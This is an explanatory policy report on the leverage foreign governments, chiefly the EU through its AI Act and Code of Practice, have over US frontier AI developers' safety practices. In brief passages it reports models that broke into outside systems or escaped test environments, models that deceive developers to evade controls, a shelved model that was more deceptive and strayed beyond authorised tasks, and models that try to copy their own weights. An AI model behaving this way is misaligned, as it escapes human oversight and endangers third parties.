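# What foreign governments can do to change the safety practices of frontier AI developers when the developers' home country does not regulate them

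## Who regulates frontier AI developers, and what is left to other governments

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer with little human direction. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the usual examples, and most lists also include Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. Most of these companies are based in the United States, where as of early December 2026 no binding federal law governs the safety of their models. People in almost every country use those models, and a model that helps a hacker or breaks into a computer system by itself can cause harm anywhere. Governments outside the United States therefore have their own reasons to care how the companies test, secure, report on and release their models.

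### The companies and their host country

OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco, Meta in Menlo Park and Google in Mountain View, all within about an hour of each other. Google DeepMind has its head office in London but belongs to Google's Californian parent, Alphabet. The American companies also have smaller research offices abroad, including in London and Zurich. Their customers are far more spread out. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) write in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?* that hundreds of millions of users have come to depend on commercial AI models.

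The host country is the one whose law governs a developer's headquarters and main research. Every other government is an outside government, including the European Union when it acts as a single body. The host's law matters most because it can apply while a model is still in training or being used only by the developer's own staff. A rule made in Brussels or Canberra usually applies when a product goes on sale there, and a company that dislikes the rule can withhold the product. The host can also fine or halt the whole business, and a developer with thousands of employees in California can't easily move away.

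China, also a host country, requires every public-facing AI service to pass a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China before release. According to Graylin and Rosenwasser, developers there had completed the filing for more than 700 large models by the end of 2025.

### The federal position in December 2026

The Trump administration set out to regulate AI less, and its formal policy has not changed. An executive order of December 2025 created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a light national framework that would override them. The administration first wavered in April 2026, when Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think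 tank CSIS, reports that National Economic Council director Kevin Hassett then said the administration was considering an order to allow the release of such models only once they were "proven safe". It also reports that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, signed agreements to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, as it already had with OpenAI and Anthropic.

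The order Trump signed on 2 June was milder than Hassett's description. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), a law firm's note to clients, describes the procedure. Federal agencies develop a classified test of how good a model is at attacking computer systems. The director of the National Security Agency uses the results to decide which models are "covered frontier models". The developer of a covered model may then give the government access for up to 30 days. After that, the model goes to "trusted partners" chosen jointly by the government and the developer, and only later to everyone else. Developers face no penalty for declining to take part, and under one clause the order cannot be read as authorising mandatory licensing. The news outlet NOTUS quoted the order's preamble: "we refuse to stifle this innovation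 with overly burdensome regulation".

Even a voluntary scheme met resistance. According to the lobbying firm BGR's summary, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the May draft allowed the government 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14. Trump was due to sign that draft on 21 May but refused a few hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, raised concerns. The version he signed in June was otherwise much the same.

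It is less clear how voluntary the scheme is in practice. Levi and colleagues warned that companies that decline to take part may be at a disadvantage when seeking government contracts. In July two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration had begun dictating which companies and agencies could use the newest models, a choice that Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. According to CNBC's report, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), the administration had also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. A White House official denied that the government approves releases.

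The text of the White House's testing framework might settle the question, but it is not public. The White House finalised the framework in August, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and had still not released it in mid-October. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*, listed what outsiders could not tell: which models the framework covers, who has been allowed to read it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last point matters a great deal to an outside government that wants to test a model before release. Conner describes the arrangement as "de facto licensing". That description rests partly on inference, but it fits the reported treatment of GPT-5.6 better than "voluntary" does.

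On 29 September came the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is simply the administration's preferred name for AI, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, point out.) OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed it, after several of them had disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems or escaped test environments. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that the signatories accepted:

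1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether it does what its developer intends) during training and deployment. These cover cyber, biological and chemical risks.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

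The Accord creates no legal duty. It mentions possible future laws or regulations but commits no one to them. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

It also had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies agreed to some at a meeting with the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire its external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies also "will aim" to hold a review meeting of their board committees by that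 date, according to the White House statement quoted in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could meet every December deadline by signing contracts and making announcements.

It is also unclear how independent the government's own testers are. CAISI, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is meant to be an independent division of the Commerce Department. But in November an Associated Press story, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), revealed that its officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

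Congress has three serious proposals before it and has passed none of them. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 4 December 2026) compares the three. All would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department, with a system of evaluations and the power to block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, which Hashim and colleagues think would put the administration's current practice into law. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, goes furthest. It would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models even before internal use, make developers liable when their models harm third parties in unintended ways, and let the government limit how fast capabilities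 grow. Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

The politics have moved quickly. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a June draft by Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte would have overridden state AI laws for three years. The first FRONTIER Act followed in July and was promoted partly for its uniform national standards, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). None of the three December proposals would override stronger state laws, but only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican backer, and it has just one. Democrats retake Congress in January, which should help, but any bill would still need either the signature of a president who wants companies to police themselves or enough votes to override his veto.

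### The state laws

Binding American rules for frontier developers exist at the state level. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the most important because most of the companies are based there. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) is a guide to the law for the companies' own staff. The law covers any developer that has trained, or begun training, a model using at least 10^26 computing operations, and it imposes stricter duties on those that also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

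California requires large developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks, work with third parties and protect their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, but does not specify how safe a model has to be. Fines of that size are small for these companies, so embarrassment and legal exposure probably put more pressure on them than the fines do.

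Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the California Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. About every three months, large developers send the same office a summary of the catastrophic risks they see in using their models internally. An outside government would struggle to impose this duty because it covers models that may never go on sale. Employees in California who work on risk are protected from retaliation if they report a serious danger.

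The list of reportable incidents is narrow, though. It covers deaths and injuries from loss of control, catastrophic harms that have occurred, thefts of model weights that lead to death or injury, and cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around its controls. An AI agent that broke into a foreign government's website without hurting anyone would not obviously qualify unless it had also deceived its developer. Even if it did, the report would go to an office in Sacramento, not to the foreign government.

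New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It resembles SB 53 but gives developers only 72 hours to report incidents and requires more detail in the framework. Illinois has approved SB 315, which goes further by requiring outside evaluation. CSIS found that lawmakers in California and New York considered the same requirement but removed it before the final text, so developers only have to disclose whether they used an outside evaluator. The Accord is more demanding on outside evaluation than the laws of the companies' home state, but it has no enforcement mechanism.

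CSIS finds more broadly that bills writing existing company practice into law have passed, while more demanding ones have failed. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's earlier SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely.

### How far the United States "declines to regulate"

The United States has no general federal law regulating frontier AI, but some states regulate it, and the federal government intervenes in individual cases. Ten days after signing an order that disclaimed licensing, the administration used export-control powers to make Anthropic cut off all foreign nationals' access to its two most capable models.

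A government that refuses to write general rules can still intervene when one model alarms it. For foreign governments, this is in some ways more awkward than a home government that regulates strictly or one that does nothing. Anyone abroad can read, rely on and build on a published rule, as they already can with the frameworks that SB 53 requires developers to publish. But an intervention in a single case may start overnight, under a framework nobody outside has seen, and end just as suddenly. The home government is also selective about which dangers it addresses. The June order applies to models based on their ability to attack computer systems, so it would not cover a model that was mediocre at hacking but dangerously helpful with biology.

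Other governments have a lot of room to act, because no federal law requires a developer to let outsiders test a model, tell a foreign country about an incident that affected it, or delay a release until its safeguards are ready.

### Leverage, and the tools for using it

All of these are safety practices, meaning things a developer regularly does to limit harm from its models, such as testing them, securing them, reporting on them or holding them back. Leverage is the ability to make a developer do something it would not otherwise have done, by changing what it stands to gain or lose. CSIS found the same four measures (a safety framework, its publication, risk assessment and risk mitigation) recurring in state laws, foreign rules and the companies' own proposals. Under this definition, then, a foreign regulator who claims credit for a developer's new published framework has to show that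 California law or the company's own plans would not have produced it anyway.

An outside government has six main tools:

- It can attach safety conditions to selling in its market, as the EU does through its AI Act.
- It can suspend or block a single product that it considers unsafe or unlawful.
- It can set up a safety institute, a public body that tests advanced models, and persuade developers to give it access, usually by voluntary agreement.
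- It can make developers liable in its own courts for harm that their models cause in the country.
- It can put conditions on the chips, chipmaking machines or data-centre sites that developers need, if it controls any of them.
- It can use the researchers and research offices on its territory, either as something the developers want to keep or as people its own law can reach.

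## Choosing a practice to change and estimating bargaining power

Before choosing any of these tools, an official has to decide which practice the developer should change, estimate what the developer would lose by refusing, and define what would count as success. Success has to be defined at the start because showing that a company changed its testing, for example, requires a record of how it tested before.

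### Naming the practice

A developer can promise to "be safer", but nobody could tell whether it had kept the promise. A usable demand names one practice, the models it covers, a deadline, and something an outsider could look at to see whether the practice changed. It also helps to know how far into the company the change would reach. Safety practices fall into six levels, starting with the shallowest:

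1. **Published documents.** The developer writes or rewrites something the public can read, such as the safety framework that California requires.
2. **Incident reports.** The developer tells a public body when something goes wrong. It might, for example, have to tell a foreign government within 72 hours that one of its agents had broken into a government system.
3. **Outside testing.** The developer lets people who don't work for it examine a model, as Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to do with the US Commerce Department's testing centre.
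4. **Product safeguards.** The developer changes what the public version of a model will do, for instance by blocking answers that would help someone grow a dangerous virus.
5. **Release decisions.** The developer delays, restricts or cancels a release, as Anthropic did in April 2026 when it limited who could use Mythos.
6. **Training or internal use.** The developer changes how it trains a model or what its own staff may do with it. It might keep an agent off the internet, even inside the company, until the agent has passed a test of whether it stays within its instructions.

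Demands further down this list generally cost the developer more and are harder for an outsider to check. Anyone can read a safety framework, but almost nobody outside a company can see what its agents are allowed to do on its own network. But deeper changes are not always more useful. Promptly warning a hospital that an agent has copied its records may prevent more harm than a new training method that no outsider can verify.

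Demands also tend to get shallower during negotiation. The lawmakers in California and New York who asked for outside evaluation, a change at the third level, got a duty to disclose, which is at the first. An official who had written down "outside testing" at the start would have to record that result as a failure, or at best as a smaller success of a different kind.

### What refusal would cost the developer

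A developer that receives a demand from a foreign government has four options. It can comply worldwide, comply only in that government's market, defy the government and keep selling there, or leave the market. If it cares only about money, it will choose the cheapest option, so the government has to make one of the two kinds of compliance cheaper than both defying it and leaving.

Suppose a developer has worldwide revenue of $40bn a year and earns 20% of it, or $8bn, in the market concerned. Half of that $8bn is profit, so leaving would cost the developer $4bn a year. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide revenue, or $1.2bn. The developer's lawyers think that if it refuses to comply, there is a 10% chance of the maximum fine and a 2% chance that the government excludes its products for a year.

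Expected cost of defiance = (10% × $1.2bn) + (2% × $4bn) = $120m + $80m = $200m a year

The developer will therefore accept demands that cost it less than about $200m a year and refuse the rest. That sum, less than two days of its worldwide revenue, would cover new documents, a reporting team and a good deal of outside testing, but probably not delaying a flagship model's worldwide release by a month.

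If the developer knows that the government will issue an exclusion order blocking its products unless it complies, it can no longer refuse and keep selling. It has to compare the demand with the $4bn it would lose by leaving, so the limit on what the government can ask for rises twentyfold.

With these inputs, a regulator gains more by making exclusion slightly more believable than by making a fine slightly more likely. Each extra percentage point on the chance of exclusion adds $40m to the cost of defiance, while each extra point on the chance of a fine adds $12m. Even if the maximum fine were certain, the total cost of defiance would reach only $1.28bn.

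A threat to exclude a developer's product is hard to make believable, because exclusion also hurts the government's own citizens and businesses. CERRE's *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), from a Brussels think tank, describes "middle powers" such as the UK, Canada, Japan and Singapore as structurally constrained because they face concentrated, largely foreign private power. The EU has a milder form of the same problem. Funcas' *EU Dependence on U.S. Technology* (2026), from a Spanish research foundation, suggests that policymakers wanted to postpone parts of the AI Act partly because Europe depends on American digital infrastructure, and warns that announcing a far-reaching law and then delaying it damages the EU's credibility. The delay has since become law, according to "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (The National Law Review, July 2026). It covers high-risk uses of AI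 such as hiring and credit, but a frontier developer might still take it as a sign that Brussels would hesitate to block its product.

The calculation also leaves out some things a developer would consider. A developer might refuse a demand that would cost little to meet because it expects twenty other governments to make the same one. It might accept an expensive demand because its business customers want reassurance, or because a public fight would come at a bad time. An official can't quantify these factors well but should at least ask whether each makes the developer more or less likely to comply.

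### Using Anthropic's reported figures

Anthropic filed publicly for a stock-market listing in October 2026, so some of the inputs can now come from published figures. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports revenue of $4.585bn for 2025 and $16.286bn for the first half of 2026. An amended filing added the third quarter. *Anthropic*, a company profile by the research firm Sacra, puts revenue for the first nine months of 2026 at $33.2bn. Its figures imply about $35bn for the twelve months to September, so the illustrative $40bn is about the right size.

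Regional revenue is harder to find. About a third of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from outside the United States, according to a one-paragraph wire report, Eastmoney's *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026). That figure covers all foreign markets, so the EU's share has to be estimated. Siegmann and Anderljung's *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) puts the EU at 15% or more of the global AI market, based on Europe's share of AI spending (about 20%), software sales (about 22%) and world output (15%). If the EU accounted for 15% of Anthropic's revenue, the company would earn about $5.3bn a year there.

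The 50% margin is defensible, though it is far above Anthropic's reported operating margins. Rijo gives an adjusted margin of 10% for the first half of 2026, and Sacra gives 15% for the third quarter, when Anthropic made an operating loss of $567m before adjustments. But these margins count the cost of training models, which Anthropic would have to pay whether or not it sold anything in Europe. The EU's value to Anthropic is the revenue it would lose by leaving minus the costs it would save. Computing is its largest cost, at $18.8bn over the nine months. Subtracting all of that from revenue, including training, leaves a margin of 43%. Subtracting only the computing used to serve customers would give a higher margin, although counting sales staff and resellers' fees would lower it. A margin of 43% is therefore a reasonable cautious figure, and it makes the EU worth about $2.3bn a year to Anthropic.

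The AI Act calculates its maximum fine from worldwide revenue in the preceding financial year, so the maximum for Anthropic depends heavily on the year in which the fine is imposed. Anthropic earned seven times as much in the first nine months of 2026 as in all of 2025. If its fourth-quarter revenue only matches the third quarter's, its revenue for 2026 will be about $50bn.

| | Illustration | Anthropic, fined in December 2026 | Anthropic, fined in January 2027 |
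|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue that sets the fine | $40bn | $4.6bn | about $50bn |
| Maximum fine (3%) | $1.2bn | $138m | $1.5bn |
| Yearly profit from the market | $4bn | $2.3bn | $2.3bn |
| Expected cost of defiance | $200m | about $60m | about $200m |
| Limit under a certain exclusion order | $4bn | $2.3bn | $2.3bn |

The result depends heavily on the two probabilities, which are still guesses. But the table shows that the same threat from the same regulator more than triples in value over the new year, which is useful to know when choosing a decision date.

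Anthropic has been short of computing power, and Sacra reports that the company blamed its lower third-quarter margin mainly on $5bn of expensive short-term capacity. It could therefore sell some of the computing it had reserved for Europeans to customers elsewhere, so leaving Europe would cost it less than $2.3bn. On the other hand, about 47% of its 2025 sales went through partners such as Amazon and Google, according to Eastmoney. An exclusion order would have to cover those partners too, and Amazon and Google both have large European businesses to protect.

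For Google, a fine based on the whole group's worldwide revenue could be far larger than anything the company earns from selling AI models in Europe, because that revenue includes advertising income.

### When a rule in one market changes the product everywhere

The calculation shows whether a developer will comply, but not whether it will apply the change worldwide. Whether it does may not matter to a regulator concerned only with its own citizens, but it matters a great deal if the danger crosses borders, as when an AI agent breaks into computers in other countries.

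In a 2012 article, the law professor Anu Bradford described how EU rules spread and called it the Brussels effect. Its two main forms are *de facto*, where companies apply EU rules to their products everywhere because it suits them, and *de jure*, where other legislatures copy the rules. According to the summary of the theory in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (Crum, 2025), the EU needs a large market, the expertise to regulate it and a willingness to set strict standards. Companies must also find it hard to move their business out of the regulator's reach, which Bradford calls inelasticity. This is true of a chatbot company, which can't relocate its European users the way a bank can book a trade in another city. The last condition, which she calls non-divisibility, is that supplying one version to the EU and another to everyone else must be hard or expensive.

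Siegmann and Anderljung turn this into two decisions. A company first asks whether the market is still worth serving under the new rules. If it stays, it asks whether to sell the compliant version elsewhere too. It will do so when:

(revenue elsewhere from the compliant version − extra cost of complying elsewhere) > (revenue elsewhere from a non-compliant version − cost of meeting other countries' rules − cost of maintaining two versions)

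The one-off cost of meeting the EU's rules doesn't affect the comparison, because the company has already paid it. The deciding factor is usually the cost of maintaining two versions, which depends on how early in development the versions have to separate. Siegmann and Anderljung call an early separation "early forking". If a rule affects how a company trains a model, the company would have to train two, and the second might cost as much as the first. If a rule only requires a label saying that a picture came from an AI, the company can show the label only to users in the EU. Siegmann and Anderljung therefore expected the Act's labelling rules to have only a weak worldwide effect. They thought a worldwide effect was likely in some cases for general-purpose models, depending partly on whether compliance required changes to a model's initial training.

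Their main precedent is the GDPR, the EU's 2018 data protection law. They cite a study in which 58% of popular websites gave American users both the right to have their data erased and the right to take it elsewhere, two rights that the GDPR created for Europeans. But after the EU's later rules on online platforms, some American firms redesigned only their EU-facing services, according to *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, an opinion article in The Brussels Times.

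Of the six levels, published documents and changes to training are the most likely to reach the whole world. Anyone anywhere can read a published document, and hardly any developer would train a separate frontier model for one region. The levels in between are easier to limit to particular places. A developer can send incident reports to one regulator, give one country's institute access, switch on a safeguard according to the user's location, or launch a product everywhere except the EU. Outside testing is a partial exception, because if a foreign institute finds a serious flaw in a model that the developer sells everywhere, fixing it for everyone is usually simpler than fixing it for one country. Published documents are the cheapest of the six levels and changes to training are the most expensive, so a government with $200m of bargaining power can obtain only the documents.

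### The sceptics' case

Siegmann and Anderljung wrote in August 2022, before ChatGPT was released and before the AI Act had any rules for general-purpose models. They thought both forms of the Brussels effect were likely for parts of the Act. Later writers have mostly been less confident, and other countries have copied the law less than Siegmann and Anderljung expected.

About a year after the Act took effect, a survey by the Washington think tank CEPA found that Canada and Brazil were the only large countries drafting similar laws, and both drafts had stalled. Peru had passed laws similar to the EU's but lacked the means to enforce them. Norway was adopting the Act itself, as it does with much EU law. The UK, Australia, New Zealand, Switzerland, Singapore and Japan had all chosen lighter approaches. South Korea passed an AI law in December 2024 that borrowed some of the EU's vocabulary,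 but its fines are capped at 30 million won (about €21,000), which a frontier developer would earn back in minutes.

CEPA gives several explanations for the EU AI Act's limited influence abroad. The Act combines product-safety checks, fundamental rights and voluntary codes in a single text that even EU lawyers struggle to follow. The EU also moved before international bodies had agreed on an approach, and its law makes companies pay for assessments before they have sold anything, which puts off governments that hope to grow their own AI industries. Two Brookings analyses, *The EU AI Act will have global impact* and *The limited global impact of the EU AI Act*, had already predicted a limited effect. However, Musthafa and Arundhati (2025) find elements of the Act in policy documents of ASEAN, the association of South-East Asian states, though these documents are cooperative and not binding.

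Others doubt that the theory applies to AI at all. Mok (2025), in *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence?*, argues that the effect is passive, since it relies on companies wanting access to the single market, while the United States and China now compete with subsidies and export controls. Many countries also want their own AI models, trained on their own languages. Crum thinks the Act is too open-ended to serve as a world standard and expects regulators to borrow from each other. Crum also points out that a few giants may not come to dominate the AI market as they did the internet economy.

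That last objection applies only weakly to frontier models, which still come from a handful of companies. The national models Mok describes could even give a government more bargaining power, because a country with a decent alternative of its own would harm itself less by excluding a foreign model.

A developer can apply EU rules everywhere even if no other parliament adopts them, so the lack of copying matters less here than the sceptics imply. Still, the EU would have more bargaining power if other countries copied its rules, because each country that made the same demand, and meant it, would add its market to what the developer stood to lose. Each would also make a separate European version less worth maintaining, because fewer customers would be left for the version that doesn't follow the rules.

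### Showing that the government caused the change

Suppose that the developer does change the practice. The official still has to show that the demand was the reason. Four checks help.

**Timing.** The change should come after the company learned of the demand. Companies often act before a law takes effect, so the period to examine starts when the demand became likely rather than when it became binding. A longer period includes more other events that could explain the change.

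A company's stated reasons for changing a practice are useful but not conclusive evidence. The company may credit a regulator it wants to please, or deny that it gave in to one. Its explanation carries more weight if it is embarrassing to the company, or if it appears in a document where a false statement has legal consequences, such as a stock-market filing.

**Regional differences.** If a developer changed the practice only where a government required it, that government almost certainly caused the change. A worldwide change is a bigger achievement but much harder to attribute, because any government or customer could have caused it.

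A company might adopt a new safety framework because of SB 53, its own plans, another government's rules, a large customer's contract or a frightening incident. An official should list these possible causes before the change happens, when they are less tempted to leave any out.

A much-quoted finding about the AI Act shows why the checks are necessary. In 2026 the Thomson Reuters Foundation, the news company's charitable arm, reported that 47% of the companies citing the Act in their public disclosures had their headquarters outside the EU. Hajdari, in *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules*, presented this as a sign that the EU was beginning to set a global standard. The data come from a voluntary disclosure scheme that the foundation runs with UNESCO. The main report on it is their *Responsible AI in practice* (2026). Altiorem's summary of that report, which has the same title, describes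 a dataset of nearly 3,000 companies in 11 sectors.

The 47% comes from a much smaller group than that. Hajdari reports that only 13% of the companies have any formal framework for governing AI, and that 53% of those mention the Act. That makes about 205 companies. About 96 of them, or roughly 3% of the whole dataset, are outside the EU, and 35% of those 96 (about 34) are American. The 47% also means little without knowing what share of all the companies in the dataset are outside the EU. If that share were 80%, foreign companies would be citing the Act far less often than European ones.

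A company that cites the Act may also be legally required to follow it, so the citation doesn't show voluntary adoption. Hajdari's article opens by saying that the foreign companies have no legal obligation to follow the Act, but later explains that it applies to any organisation whose AI systems are used in the EU. In *EU AI Act*, Greenleaf distinguishes between a law that reaches companies abroad and companies that choose to extend the law's standards to their business elsewhere. Bradford's definition of the Brussels effect covers only the second, and the 96 companies probably include examples of both.

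The finding does badly on the four checks. It is a single snapshot, so it can't show what changed or when. A citation doesn't show why a company included it, or whether the company treats Europeans differently from anyone else. Customers, investors or other countries' laws could have prompted the same sentence in a company report. The change is also at the shallowest level, that of published documents. There is reason to doubt that practices changed much, because Thomson Reuters reports from the same research that 72% of the companies carry out no AI impact assessments. The foundation's own description of the effect, visible but "not yet broad-based", is fair.

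According to the foundation cited in Hajdari's article, Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and xAI aligned themselves with parts of the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose models to keep their access to the European market. That motive fits the calculation above, but it is the foundation's account of why the companies acted. Aligning with part of a code may also mean only that a company wrote down what it was already doing.

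The checks can also rule out a government as the cause of a change. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. This was a release decision, the fifth of the six levels, and a foreign regulator would like to claim credit for it. According to "OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports" (Reuters, September 2026), OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's own standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do.

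The stated reason was therefore internal, and embarrassing for a company to give. OpenAI held the model back everywhere, so no regional difference points to a particular government. OpenAI signed the White House Accord the day after the news came out, which suggests pressure from its home country as another explanation. No foreign government is known to have asked for the delay. If one had asked a week earlier, the delay would have looked like a result of its request.

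## Setting safety conditions for market access: the EU's rules for general-purpose models

The EU has used access to its market more than any other outside government. Its AI Act requires any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU to meet certain duties, wherever the company has its headquarters. The duties have applied since August 2025, but for the first year the European Commission could not investigate, order changes or fine anyone, as Soares (2026) explains in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. The Commission gained those powers on 2 August 2026, so there are only four months of evidence on how developers behave when it can enforce the rules.

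### Which models the rules cover

The Act sorts models mainly by how much computing went into training them, on the assumption that those trained with the most are the most likely to be dangerous. The lower category covers all general-purpose models, and the Commission set the threshold for it at 10^23 operations, according to the technology news site TechInformed. A company that modifies someone else's model comes under the rules only if the modification takes a lot of computing, which the Commission expected to happen very rarely.

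The upper category is general-purpose models with systemic risk. Article 51 presumes that a model is in this category if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer has two weeks to notify the Commission. The developer can argue that its model doesn't carry such risks, but Kodama and Chen note that it must meet the safety duties unless the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, grants a waiver.

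The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts. The Commission considers things like the model's abilities and how many people and businesses use it. This power will matter more if developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computing.

Neither route covers a model that a developer never puts on the market. In *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Henry Papadatos, who commented on drafts of the code, calls this a crucial gap because a model used only by its developer's own staff could still escape their control.

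### What the Act and the Code ask for

Article 53 applies to every general-purpose model. Its provider (the Act's word for the company that puts a model on the market) must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Article 55 adds four duties for models with systemic risk:

1. Evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave.
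2. Assess and reduce systemic risks.
3. Keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay.
4. Protect the model and the hardware it runs on with adequate cybersecurity.

The Act doesn't say how much testing is enough or how small a risk has to be. The Code of Practice, a voluntary document written by independent experts and published on 10 July 2025, was meant to fill in that detail. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers, and its chapter on safety and security is for the few with the most advanced models.

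A developer that signs the safety chapter commits to identifying a model's risks, analysing how large they are and deciding whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and repeats the process. It must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control over the model. For each risk, it must set measurable limits in advance and explain how they guide its decisions, according to the Code's wording in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025). It then uses those limits to determine whether it may go on developing, releasing or using the model.

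Developers record all this in two documents. The Safety and Security Framework describes the developer's general method, much as earlier safety frameworks did. The Model Report shows how the developer applied that method to one model, and the AI Office should receive it before the model goes on sale. The public gets summaries of both.

The developer must also bring in qualified, independent outside evaluators for each new frontier model, unless the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. Kodama and Chen list what evaluators should have under the Code, which is unusually specific on this point. The Code recommends giving them at least twenty working days with the model before release. Where security allows, access may include the model's internal workings and a version with most of its safeguards removed, so that testers can see what it can do as well as what it normally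 refuses.

The developer has to name the attackers its security is meant to stop. These must include criminals and other groups not backed by a state, the company's own insiders, and the model itself if it tries to copy its weights elsewhere. California only asks developers to describe whatever security they have chosen and stick to it.

The deadline for reporting an incident depends on the harm:

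| Incident | Time to report to the AI Office |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

Until the incident is resolved, the developer must send an update at least every four weeks. Within 60 days of resolving it, the developer must submit a final report covering the root cause and what it did in response. The Code covers a serious break-in even if nobody is injured, which California's list might not.

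### Who signed

The Commission announced about 26 signatories on 1 August 2025, as Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews. In September 2026 the Commission's page, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, listed 21 full signatories, without explaining the lower number. The list includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral AI, as well as companies with much smaller models, for which the safety chapter may have little practical meaning.

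xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It still has to meet the Act's transparency and copyright duties, but must show in some other way that it does. Meta refused to sign at all. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of the best-known Chinese developers, are not on the list either.

A company that refuses to sign the Code must still comply with the Act. In guidelines that Kodama and Chen quote, the Commission says it expects such a company to explain how its own measures meet the law, for instance by comparing them with the Code's. It also warns that the company may receive more requests for information and for access to its models. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories expected less scrutiny and smaller fines. Signing therefore offers a company that has to comply anyway these advantages for fairly little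 extra work. This difference in treatment is why the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

Signing the Code does not prove that a company complies with the law. The Commission says signatories can demonstrate compliance by adhering to the Code, with less paperwork and more legal certainty than by other methods. This is weaker than the "presumption of conformity" that Papadatos describes, in which regulators assume that companies following the Code obey the law. The AI Office can still investigate a signatory it suspects of ignoring its commitments.

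### The powers in force since August 2026

高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, matches the Commission's powers to four articles of the Act. Each gives the Commission a different way to put pressure on a developer:

- **Article 91, information.** The AI Office can demand the documents that the Act requires and any further information it needs to check compliance. Refusing is an offence in itself, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models*, so a company can't avoid trouble by staying silent.
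- **Article 92, evaluation and access.** If the documents don't settle the matter, or if the Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can test the model or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission adopted detailed procedures on 20 July 2026, and the law firm Sorainen notes that they cover access through an API, the connection through which other software uses a model.
- **Article 93, changes to the model or its sale.** The Commission can require a provider to comply with its duties or reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict a model's sale, or order the provider to withdraw or recall it.
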